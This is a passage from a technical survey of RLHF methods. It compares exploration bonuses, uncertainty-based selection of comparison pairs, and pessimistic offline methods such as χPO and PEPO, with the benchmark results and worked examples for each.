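| | VPO | 22.53 | 21.84 | 22.15 |
| *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Llama 3 8B | DPO | 23.27 | 23.68 | 27.33 |
| | XPO | 22.14 | 24.65 | 29.35 |

Cen and colleagues trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using a small ranking model, PairRM, instead of human labellers. They emphasise VPO's score of 22.53 after the first round, but by the third round VPO and DPO were level. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten, VPO finished slightly ahead of DPO, 7.61 to 7.46. They took the DPO figures from the SELM project, whose training settings they followed.

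XPO's lead appeared only after the first round. By the third, it was two points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points ahead on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. It also avoided most of the drop in mathematics that DPO showed between the first round and the last. However, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* cautions that changing the random seed alone can move win rates on the two chat benchmarks by three to four points, which is more than XPO's lead on either.

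XPO performed comparably to a model from an earlier project that had generated four times as many responses and used the best and worst of eight for each comparison. The earlier model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 31.7, but lower on Arena-Hard, at 23.1 compared with XPO's 27.2.

In a separate test on summarisation, Cen and colleagues used two small PaLM 2 models, one as the policy and one as the labeller. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's during training but ended higher. Similarly, in their simulations with ten arms, a well-chosen α slightly increased regret over the first 100 iterations and reduced it later. *Self-Exploring Language Models* reports consistent improvements for SELM on Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, with little extra computation.

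Li and colleagues later tested all of these losses in one setup, with three rounds of training and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. The table shows percentage win rates against each starting model on held-out prompts.

| Loss | Mistral Instruct v0.3 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three variants | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

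GEB clearly beat DPO on both models, by one to three points, which none of the three 2024 methods did. Its best variant also beat DPO by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. GEB barely changed the variety of responses. For example, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0% with DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% with GEB.

A bonus should matter most when the starting model rarely produces good responses, and general chat prompts do little to test this. Li and colleagues therefore took about 17,000 mathematics problems, removed some 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest, using a program to check the answers. Given 16 attempts per problem, the DPO model solved 57.8% of OlympiadBench and 23.2% of the AIME 2025 competition problems, while the GEB models solved 64.6% to 65.8% of the first set and 28.2% to 29.5% of the second. These are the largest gains in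 any of the online experiments, but the only baseline was DPO, so it is unclear whether XPO or VPO would have done equally well.

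## Choosing which responses to compare by model uncertainty

Exploration bonuses change the responses the policy generates. A simpler approach leaves the policy unchanged, samples several responses to each prompt, and uses uncertainty only to choose which pair of responses people should compare. This avoids the search over policies that an enhancer requires.

### Three ways to use the same uncertainty

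Suppose a learner has sampled three responses, D, E and F, and four reward functions fit its past comparisons equally well. Three of the functions agree and the fourth differs.

| Response | Reward under functions 1–3 | Reward under function 4 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| F | −1.0 | 1.5 |

An optimistic learner ranks each response by the highest reward that any of the functions gives it, so it picks E.

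Thompson sampling draws one function at random and picks the best response under it, which is D three times out of four and E otherwise. It never picks F, because F is not the best under any function. Double Thompson sampling gets a pair by drawing until two draws give different responses, which here are always D and E.

An information-directed learner picks the pair for which the functions' predictions differ most. Functions 1–3 give D a 95% chance of beating F, while function 4 gives it 62%. The predictions are closer for D against E (62% and 38%) and for E against F (92% and 73%), so the learner compares D with F. This label can be useful even though F is never the best response. If F wins, function 4, which also ranks E above D, becomes about eight times as plausible relative to the others. If the learner compared D with E instead and E won, function 4 would become only 1.6 times as plausible.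 But if F's reward were uncertain for reasons unrelated to D and E, comparing D with F would reveal nothing about which response is best.

Disagreement between the functions is different from a close contest between the responses. If each of the four functions gave two responses equal rewards, they would all predict a 50% chance of either being preferred, and the learner would gain nothing by asking. Even large disagreements about rewards can be unimportant, because they barely change the predicted probabilities at the flat ends of the logistic curve.

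The best rule depends partly on who reads the responses. SEA, the algorithm in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), picks the first response by Thompson sampling. If the system is serving users, it picks the second the same way, so both have some chance of being the best. If paid labellers make the comparisons, it picks the response whose predicted chance of beating the first is most uncertain.

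### Getting many rewards from one network

An ordinary reward model returns one number and no measure of its uncertainty. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index, and returns a different plausible reward for each value of the index. The simplest version is an ensemble, in which the index selects one of several separately trained members. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) used an ensemble of language models, drawing one for each prompt to write both responses. An ensemble takes less compute if all members share one large network and each has its own small output network, called a head.

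Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this design with ten heads. Heads trained on the same data tend to become alike, so they gave each head different random starting weights and penalised movement away from those weights. They kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed. It wrote 100 responses to each prompt, an exploration rule chose two, and a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated a person's choice between them. At test time, the learned reward model picked the best of 100 new responses.

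Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 comparisons, it matched the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000. Infomax, the information-directed rule, was strong early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept choosing comparisons that refined the reward estimates of responses already known to be poor, as in the comparison of D with F when the errors are unrelated.

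They also tested Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward estimate and picks responses with probability proportional to e^(r/τ). When the candidate responses are sampled from the language model, this approximates greedy sampling from the Gibbs policy with η = 1/τ. It was the best of the rules that ignored uncertainty, but it did much worse than double Thompson sampling. For one prompt, the simulator chose one response over another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 comparisons, Boltzmann exploration still favoured the less preferred response, while double Thompson sampling had corrected the same mistake. The experiment had no explicit KL penalty, so it does not test the theory that such a penalty makes greedy sampling sufficient.

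### A system that updates both models

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extended this work in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* by also training the language model. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on demonstrations but not on comparisons. The reward model uses the same underlying network and adds a head for its main estimate and an ensemble of 100 members. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random initial weights and one trained on the data. Where comparisons determine the reward, the trained network can compensate for the random one, but elsewhere the members continue to differ. The head and ensemble increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

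Training proceeds in batches of 64 prompts. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, choosing every token from the five most probable. Each ensemble member predicts the choice probability for all 120 possible pairs of responses. For each prompt, the learner submits for comparison the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the members. After receiving the 64 choices, it updates the main reward estimate, then the ensemble, and finally the policy.

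One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers, so only this comparison can indicate which answer is correct.

The policy learns from the reward model's predictions. If the predicted chance that a response beats its partner is 73%, the response gets a signal of 0.23 and the partner gets −0.23. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to both signals, which they call an affirmative nudge. Without it, online training improved for a time and then collapsed. The KL penalty is also unusual because it measures departure from a moving average of the policy's past weights instead of from a fixed reference policy.

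With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

### What produced the tenfold gain

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, which helps to separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of choosing uncertain pairs.

| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Pair submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses |
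| Periodic | Policy retrained every 25,600 choices | Two random responses |
| Online | Policy updated every 64 choices | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Policy updated every 64 choices | Most uncertain pair out of 16 |

The online and information-directed versions differ mainly in how they choose pairs. The information-directed version also has a larger head for its main estimate, but a larger head did not improve the other algorithms. Its higher win rate is therefore good evidence that using uncertainty to choose pairs helped.

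The step from offline to online training is harder to interpret because it simultaneously adds fresh responses, the nudge, and extra training pairs that only the reward model has judged. The periodic version doesn't separate these effects at 20,000 choices, since it has not yet replaced its first policy by then. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring large gains, but they give the tenfold figure only for the complete system and show the separate contributions as curves, without numbers.

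A reward model, rather than people, labeled the comparisons and judged the final policies. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also assumed, so the experiment leaves out cyclic preferences and any other way in which people depart from Bradley-Terry. Asghari and colleagues state that they do not provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

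The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain with a million choices, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. They then estimated that offline training would need a billion choices to match their system's million, which is 5,000 times as many as the largest offline run. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for their system as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to the fitted slopes, and the measured tenfold gain is much more reliable.

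### Guarantees for active queries

There is no proof of how many comparisons the DeepMind system needs, but such proofs exist for simpler learners that choose what to ask. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, let the learner choose the prompt as well as the responses. In each round it submits the prompt and pair with the largest width, and at the end it picks the response with the highest estimated reward, without adding a bonus or penalty. For linear rewards, its loss on any prompt after T comparisons is at most of order d√(κ/T), up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest inverse slope of the logistic curve. The proof, like the one for the enhancer, relies on the learner always choosing the pair with the largest width.

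They also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error. In their example, all but one of N prompts provide information about the same feature, and the answer to the remaining prompt depends mostly on a different feature. With a million prompts and 1,000 comparisons, there is at least a 99.8% chance that the learner never sees the unusual prompt and gets it wrong, losing about 14 in reward. This is the loss on the worst prompt, and the average over all million prompts is about 0.00001.

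In a sentiment task with GPT-2, Das and colleagues' actively trained reward model was more accurate with 5% of the comparisons than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, with Gemma 2B and dialogue prompts, responses from the actively trained model won 60% of the time against those from a model trained on random comparisons. Das and colleagues filled more than half of the second test's training set with close pairs to highlight the importance of selection, so the advantage could be smaller on ordinary data.

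*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* combines active queries with optimism. Its algorithm, APPO, picks one response at random, then picks the response with the highest upper bound on its lead over the first. It asks for a label only if the pair's width exceeds a threshold. If the best response to every prompt leads all inferior ones by at least Δ, regret is of order d²/Δ and the number of labels is of order d²/Δ², however long the learner runs. The learner must know Δ to set the threshold. With language models, two responses can be almost equally good, which can make Δ very small. If Δ is 0.001, the bound on labels is of order one million times d².

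### Uncertainty without an ensemble

ADPO, the language-model version of APPO, replaces the width with the gap between the two responses' estimated rewards. It collects a label when the gap is small and uses the model's prediction when the gap is large. (The printed rule has the inequality reversed, but a higher threshold led to more labels in the experiments, which fits the rule as described here.) A single reward estimate cannot distinguish responses that are nearly equal from responses whose rewards are poorly estimated, so ADPO may collect labels for nearly equal pairs, where they are close to random and add little information. APPO's guarantee does not apply to ADPO.

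ADPO averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks using 32,000 labels, while DPO averaged 58.66 using 62,000. The whole advantage came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0. Without the model's own labels in training, ADPO's average fell to about 58.5, so the benefit did not come only from choosing which responses to compare.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no gain from active selection in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Selection prevented some severe losses of general ability in Gemma 2B but did not raise its win rate. The selection rule first picks prompts for which the model's responses vary most, then picks pairs with the largest estimated reward gap, which are the pairs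 whose outcome the model predicts most confidently. The result is a reason for caution about simple substitutes for uncertainty, but it provides little evidence about ensembles.

### Better comparisons without optimism

The DeepMind system's ensemble affects only which pair people compare. The policy learns from the main reward estimate, which is not raised for uncertain responses. The system's success therefore supports exploration guided by uncertainty, but is not direct evidence for upper confidence bounds or for bonuses added to training losses.

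*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests its own method, also called AERO, alongside SEA and COPO, whose loss is the DPO loss plus an optimistic bonus for rarely seen responses. In AERO, each ensemble member votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the votes are divided, the method requests an outside label. Otherwise, the ensemble labels a pair itself. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at the end of training, with the number of outside labels in brackets.

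| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 12.85 (64,000) | 8.81 (64,000) | 40.47 (38,400) |
| COPO | 12.50 (64,000) | 11.09 (64,000) | 38.85 (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.23 (45,300) | 11.54 (45,300) | 44.36 (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.32 (31,500) | 11.71 (27,300) | 44.39 (18,300) |

SEA and AERO scored higher than COPO with fewer labels, although the differences on Llama 3.2 1B are within the noise. When Singhal and colleagues chose at random which prompts received outside labels, AERO's win rate fell, so its choice of prompts mattered. But SEA and AERO, unlike COPO, also train on labels from the ensemble, and Singhal and colleagues had to adapt COPO to a setting it was not designed for. So although the comparison favours these two systems over one optimistic method, it does not show that optimism caused the difference.

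An upper bound can also help to choose pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested DeltaUCB, a rule that picks the pair in which one response could plausibly beat the other by the most. In the earlier example, it would compare E with F. DeltaUCB produced better training data than infomax or double Thompson sampling, but so did a rule without upper bounds that pairs the best response under one random draw with the worst under another. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the success of both rules to pairing responses that differ greatly in quality, which makes good training examples.

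Selection is also limited to responses that the policy has already written, as is best-of-n sampling. A bonus in the policy's reward does not have this limit. In the earlier example where the learner underestimates C at η = 10, a set of 16 responses to a prompt includes C only 13% of the time.

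## Lower confidence bounds for a fixed set of comparisons

The exploration methods described so far collect more comparisons where the learner is unsure. A learner with a fixed data set cannot do that, so it has to limit the damage from wrong estimates. With numeric rewards, it can subtract the confidence width from each estimate. The ellipsoid for feature differences allows the same approach with comparisons.

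### Maximum likelihood with a penalty

Zhu and colleagues start with the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ and its ellipsoid. They score each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid give it. If φ(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v is the reference vector, the score is

zᵀθ̂ − c √( zᵀV⁻¹z ), where z = φ(π) − v.

The learner returns the policy with the highest score, a method that Zhu and colleagues call pessimistic MLE.

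The penalty applies to the policy's average features, which makes it smaller than the average of separate penalties for each response. Suppose two equally common prompts have responses with feature differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a width of 1. The average of the two widths is 1, but the width of the average difference, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.71. It is smaller because the same weights determine the rewards for both prompts, and the worst weights for one prompt are usually not the worst for the other.

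The guarantee follows from the same inequalities as for arms with numeric rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most 2c√(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z is now the difference between the best policy's average features and v. When the comparisons cover the best policy well, the loss falls at the rate √(d/n) for n comparisons and d features. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

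### One comparison that misleads a greedy learner

This setting has no KL penalty, so the best policy outputs the response with the highest reward. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which a greedy learner fails while a pessimistic one succeeds. People compare response 1 with response 2 many times, and response 2 with response 3 only once.

The table covers the case where response 1 wins as often as expected in 1,000 comparisons with response 2, and response 2 then wins its single comparison with response 3. The widths use response 3 as the baseline and λ = 1, before scaling by c.

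| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Response 2 has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, only the cap on the length of θ limits the estimated weight of the first feature. The greedy learner then picks response 1 and loses 1.0. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.27, however many times people compare responses 1 and 2. (The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1.)

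Response 4 never appears in the data, but the learner has good evidence about it because it differs from response 3 only in the second feature, just as response 1 differs from response 2. With a multiplier c between 2.0 and 3.2, the penalised learner rejects response 1 and picks response 4. The theorem probably requires a larger c. The learner would then pick response 3 and lose 0.1 until further comparisons of responses 1 and 2 made the penalty on response 4 small enough for it to switch.

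A KL penalty changes how much the greedy learner loses by its mistake. Suppose the reference policy generated the 2,002 responses in this data set, and that it generates response 3 about once in 2,000 attempts and never generates response 4. At η = 1, the best policy generates response 3 in only 0.1% of attempts, and the greedy learner loses about 0.001 by its mistake. At η = 10, that frequency rises to 86%, and the greedy learner loses 0.19 by the same mistake.

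Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not apply directly to neural networks. For rewards that are not linear in known features, their error bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. They suggest that regularisation towards the original model, such as the KL penalty in InstructGPT, can introduce pessimism instead. The main disagreement in later work is whether the KL penalty is strong enough to do this.

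### Pessimism on top of a KL penalty

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the two devices. Its learner fits a reward r̂ by least squares, subtracts a width b(x, y) from it, and takes the Gibbs policy for r̂ − b. This is the online algorithm that adds a bonus to the main policy's reward, with the sign of the bonus reversed.

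The proof also mirrors the online one, where the loss was at most η times the mean squared error under some policy between the best one and the learner's own. Optimism made that error largest at the learner's own policy. With pessimism, the penalised reward f = r̂ − b is at or below the true reward r, so a larger squared error goes with a lower f − r. The covariance in the online proof then cannot be positive, and the bound is largest at the best policy:

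J(π_r) − J(π_f) ≤ η × (average of (f − r)² over responses from π_r).

This suits an offline learner, because a data set can cover the best policy without covering every policy the learner might have chosen.

The inequality fails when the learner overestimates a reward. In the three-response example at η = 10, if C's reward is 0.5 but the learner estimates it as 1.0, the learner loses 0.20. But the best policy produces C less than 1% of the time, so η times the squared error under that policy is only 0.022.

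To measure coverage, Zhao, Ji and colleagues compare disagreement about a single response with average disagreement over the data. For each response, D²(x, y) is the largest value, over all pairs of candidate rewards f and f′, of

[f(x, y) − f′(x, y)]² / (average of (f − f′)² over responses from π_ref).

They then average D² over responses from the best policy. The number of samples needed for a loss of ε is of order

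η × (average D² under the best policy) × log N / ε,

where N is the number of candidate rewards, or a covering number if there are infinitely many.

If there is one prompt and each response has its own reward, D² is 1 divided by the response's reference probability, which gives 100 for C. Averaged over the best policy's responses, D² is 3.7 at η = 1 and 58 at η = 10. Without the penalty, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* had reached the 1/ε rate only with the largest D² of any response, which is 100 at both values of η. Pessimism therefore saves a lot of data when the best policy stays close to the reference, and much less when it moves far from it.

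Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. If C_max is the largest ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, some problems require on the order of

(the smaller of η/ε and 1/ε²) × C_max × log N

samples from any algorithm. The first quantity is smaller only when ε is below 1/η. At η = 100, for instance, the faster rate becomes relevant only for losses below 0.01. The upper and lower bounds also use different measures of coverage, so they do not match exactly.

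The result assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the true reward belongs to a known class, and that the reference policy generated all the data. The main theorem uses numeric rewards, but Zhao, Ji and colleagues extend it to Bradley-Terry comparisons by redefining D² for pairs, and obtain bounds of similar order.

They checked the predictions in simulations and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With two arms, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. On MNIST, they compared a uniform reference policy with one that gave half its probability to the digit 0 and spread the rest evenly. Under the KL penalty, the two policies gave clearly different losses with few samples, but the difference vanished as the number of samples grew. These are small problems, where coverage is far better than it would be for text.

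Two later papers build on this result. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses pessimism to reach the 1/ε rate with the two policies in the KL divergence swapped. The usual proof by derivatives does not work well in that case, so the paper splits up the loss in a new way. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes only that the data cover the best policy, and describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for learning.

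### A fine-tuning term from a worst-case reward

Computing D² for a neural network means searching over pairs of reward functions, which is the same difficulty that online learners face with widths. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid the search by training each policy against an unfavourable reward. The learner looks for the policy π that maximises

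the minimum over r of { α [ J(r, π) − average of r over π_base ] + log-loss of r },

where J(r, π) is the value of π after the KL penalty if r is the true reward, π_base is a fixed baseline policy, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. A reward that makes π look bad lowers the first term, but it raises the log-loss if it conflicts with the comparisons. Subtracting the baseline's average reward removes the unknown level of the rewards.

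The first step towards a loss that developers can use is to swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the learner chooses the reward before the policy. This is valid for a convex class of rewards, because the expression is concave in π and convex in r. For each reward, the best policy is then the Gibbs policy, and the same substitutions as in the derivation of VPO lead to VPO's offline loss, with π_base as the calibration policy:

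DPO loss − (α/η) × average over π_base of log π,

apart from a constant that doesn't depend on π.

The second term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from π_base. Developers who add a fine-tuning loss to DPO to stabilize training therefore also make the learner pessimistic.

Suppose people have compared only A with B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of A and B, so it is the same for a policy that writes C 1% of the time and one that writes C 99% of the time, as long as that ratio is the same. But the log probability of every winning response is 4.6 lower under the second policy, so the extra fine-tuning term strongly favours the first.

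The effect on C depends on the baseline. As with VPO, using the reference policy leaves C at its reference probability of 1%. If the baseline consists of the winning responses in the data, C never appears in it, and the term pushes C's probability towards zero. C is the best response in this example, so the learner gives up a possible improvement in return for protection against a bad response.

### The case against relying on the KL penalty

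*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty alone is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. Its method, χPO, adds a second penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

The difference between the two penalties becomes clear from a bound on how much an estimation error e can inflate a policy's apparent value. If the reference policy wrote the data, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

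average of |e| over π ≤ √( average of (π/π_ref)² over π_ref ) × √( average of e² over π_ref ).

The second root shrinks as the data set grows. The first depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, and equals √(1 + 2χ²), where

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average over π_ref of (π/π_ref − 1)² / 2.

A policy with a small chi-squared divergence therefore can't gain much from errors in the reward, and penalizing this divergence acts as a confidence width, so the learner doesn't have to compute one.

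A small KL divergence gives no such protection. Suppose a policy assigns 1% probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in 100 million attempts, and otherwise copies the reference. The KL divergence is only 0.13, but the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000. The data will almost certainly not include that response, so its estimated reward could be badly wrong.

The KL penalty does not capture this because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The table compares the penalties for a response that the policy writes 10 or 1,000 times as often as the reference does. With η = 10, the last two rows show how much higher the response's reward must be than that of a response whose probability is unchanged.

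| | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty per unit of probability | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty per unit of probability | 4.1 | 499 |
| Reward lead needed with KL alone | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Reward lead needed with both penalties | 1.13 | 100.6 |

Under the KL penalty, making the ratio 100 times as large takes only three times the reward lead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.7 is enough to make a response 1,000 times as likely.

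Ratios this large are easy to reach in text because, as Jiang and Xie describe, the probability ratios of individual steps multiply over a sequence. If a policy makes each token of a 100-token response 7% more likely, the whole response becomes about 870 times as likely.

χPO changes the link between reward and policy. Write u for the ratio π/π_ref. With the KL penalty alone, the best policy satisfies

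r(x, y) = (1/η) log u + a term that depends only on the prompt.

With both penalties at the same strength, this becomes

r(x, y) = (1/η) (u + log u) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The term that depends only on the prompt still cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the learner can keep the DPO loss and replace log u with u + log u for both responses. For small u, the logarithm dominates and the method behaves much like DPO, but for large u the reward must grow in proportion to u. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 10, a response can become up to 22,000 times as likely under the KL penalty, but less than nine times as likely under the combined penalty.

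In the three-response example at η = 10, suppose the learner again estimates C's reward as 1.0. The combined penalty raises C's probability to only 4.4%, compared with 56% under KL alone. If C's true reward is 0.5, the learner loses 0.005 on the original KL-regularised objective instead of 0.20. But if the estimate is correct, the learner loses 0.066 by using C so rarely, whereas it would lose nothing under the KL penalty alone. The chi-squared term applies equally to accurate and inaccurate estimates because it depends only on the reference probabilities, not on the comparisons.

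Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a related result for objectives with a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty. A learner that uses its fitted reward without adjustment needs on the order of η log N / ε samples, with no coverage factor. In their simulations, better coverage reduced the loss under the KL penalty but made almost no difference under the chi-squared penalty once there were enough samples.

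The learner still needs good data when it uses the chi-squared penalty. Its loss is measured against the best policy under this penalty, which stays close to the reference. If a much better response is rare in the data, that policy also rarely produces it, so misjudging the response adds little to the loss.

### Pessimism without knowing who wrote the data

Both χPO and the fine-tuning term require some knowledge of the policy that generated the data. In practice, developers often train a small model on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a range of models including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain. A response can then be common in the data but rare under the reference policy, and χPO treats such a response as uncertain even though its quality is well measured.

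*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PEPO, a method that uses an ensemble of policies. PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. Every policy uses the same frozen network with its own small trained adapter, which adds about 0.5% to 1.5% to the number of parameters.

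The training loss also contains a small shift that reduces the reward lead each policy gives the winner. In the theory, this shift changes the win rate of a response that won w of n comparisons from w/n to w/(n + 2), as if it had lost two more times. Barla and colleagues used a constant shift of 0.1 in their experiments and found that its exact size made little difference.

PEPO then adjusts the rewards implied by the policies to a common level and gives each response the lowest one. The combined policy is the Gibbs policy for these lowest rewards. If two policies imply the same rewards for A and B, but at η = 10 one generates C 56% of the time and the other 0.9%, the combined policy generates C about 0.9% of the time. If every policy had implied a reward of 1.0 for C, the combined policy would have generated C 56% of the time, even if C were rare under the reference policy.

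Normalising the combined policy would require a sum over all possible responses, so Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling. One policy proposes a response, and the learner is less likely to accept it if another policy gives it a much lower probability. This produces exact samples but is slow when the policies differ. As training continued, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one GPU. The large experiments therefore use a faster approximation, which takes the lowest probability that any of the policies gives each possible next token and then renormalises. This cut the time to about 1.25 hours.

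### The guarantee and its limits

PEPO's guarantee covers a finite number of prompts X and responses K, with a separate reward for each response to each prompt. It uses two measures of coverage. C* is the average over prompts of the sum of π²/π_data, where π is the best policy and π_data is the unknown policy that wrote the data. C_max is the largest ratio π/π_data. With n comparisons, the loss is at most of the order of the smaller of

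√( C* e^(R_max) X K² / n ) and η C_max e^(R_max) X K² / n,

up to logarithmic factors and polynomials in R_max, the largest possible reward.

Both expressions depend only on how well the data cover the best policy, and the learner doesn't need to know π_data. The second expression gives the 1/ε rate for strong regularisation. Barla and colleagues compare the first expression with the guarantees for the other two methods in the same finite setting. The table leaves out logarithms, the number of prompts, and factors exponential in R_max.

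| Method | What the learner must know | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning term | A policy that the data cover well | K (C*)⁴ / ε² |
| χPO | The policy that wrote the data | K (C*)² / ε² |
| PEPO | Nothing about that policy | K² C* / ε² |

PEPO's bound is smaller than χPO's only if C* is larger than the number of responses, K. If the learner knows C* in advance, χPO's bound improves to K C* / ε² and is always smaller than PEPO's. For 100-token responses, K² is about 10^940, so PEPO's bound is too large to be directly meaningful for language models. The guarantees for χPO and the fine-tuning term also apply to more general classes of functions, although the fine-tuning term needs a convex class.

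The theory also requires a larger ensemble than the experiments used. For any one pair of responses, the probability that all L policies overestimate the win rate is at most e^(−2L/7). To cover every pair, L must be at least (7/2) log(XK²/δ). With one prompt, three responses and δ = 0.05, this requires 19 policies. The experiments used two to four. With three, the bound on the failure probability for a single pair is 42%.

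The proof also has a gap because it assumes that each policy can match the adjusted win rate of every pair separately. A policy implies one reward per response, so the reward difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%, a policy that matches both rates implies that A beats C 69% of the time. When the data also give 60% for A over C, no policy can match all three rates, and the adjustment does not remove this conflict.

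### Tests on language models

Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback for multiple epochs, or passes through the data. They measured each trained model's win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell sharply, the pattern of overoptimisation. With a large enough ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. Two policies were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models, and three for the Llama model. PEPO also performed well on Yi-34B.

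Stopping DPO early did not solve the problem, because developers cannot easily tell when to stop. They usually go by the loss on held-out comparisons, but the epoch with the lowest loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates.

The table gives each method's win rate in per cent at its best epoch, with standard errors.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning term |
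|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

PEPO leads χPO by four to five points, well outside the standard errors. But all runs used a single random seed, so those errors measure variation between prompts and not between training runs. PEPO also combines several models, which can improve answers without any pessimism. A comparison with a plain average of the same policies would have separated the effect of combining models from the effect of pessimism.

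A smaller experiment, with three responses whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1, tests the explanation more directly. The data come from a policy that writes the best response 93% of the time. When the reference policy was the same as the data policy, PEPO and χPO both outperformed DPO. Barla and colleagues then used a reference policy that wrote one of the worse responses 99.95% of the time, with η = 1,000. PEPO still found the best response, but DPO and χPO did not.

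DPO failed because the data contained too little information about the inferior responses, so DPO could overestimate their rewards. χPO failed because its link function limited how much probability it could give the best response, which had a reference probability of only 0.025%. Even if the learner knew all the rewards exactly, the combined penalty at this η would limit that response to a probability of about 12%, while the KL penalty alone would allow almost 100%.

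Making the ensemble larger than necessary reduced PEPO's performance on the two 7-billion-parameter models, because each policy trained on less data. In a simulation with 20 responses, an ensemble of three policies also learned fastest, although every ensemble size eventually found the best response.

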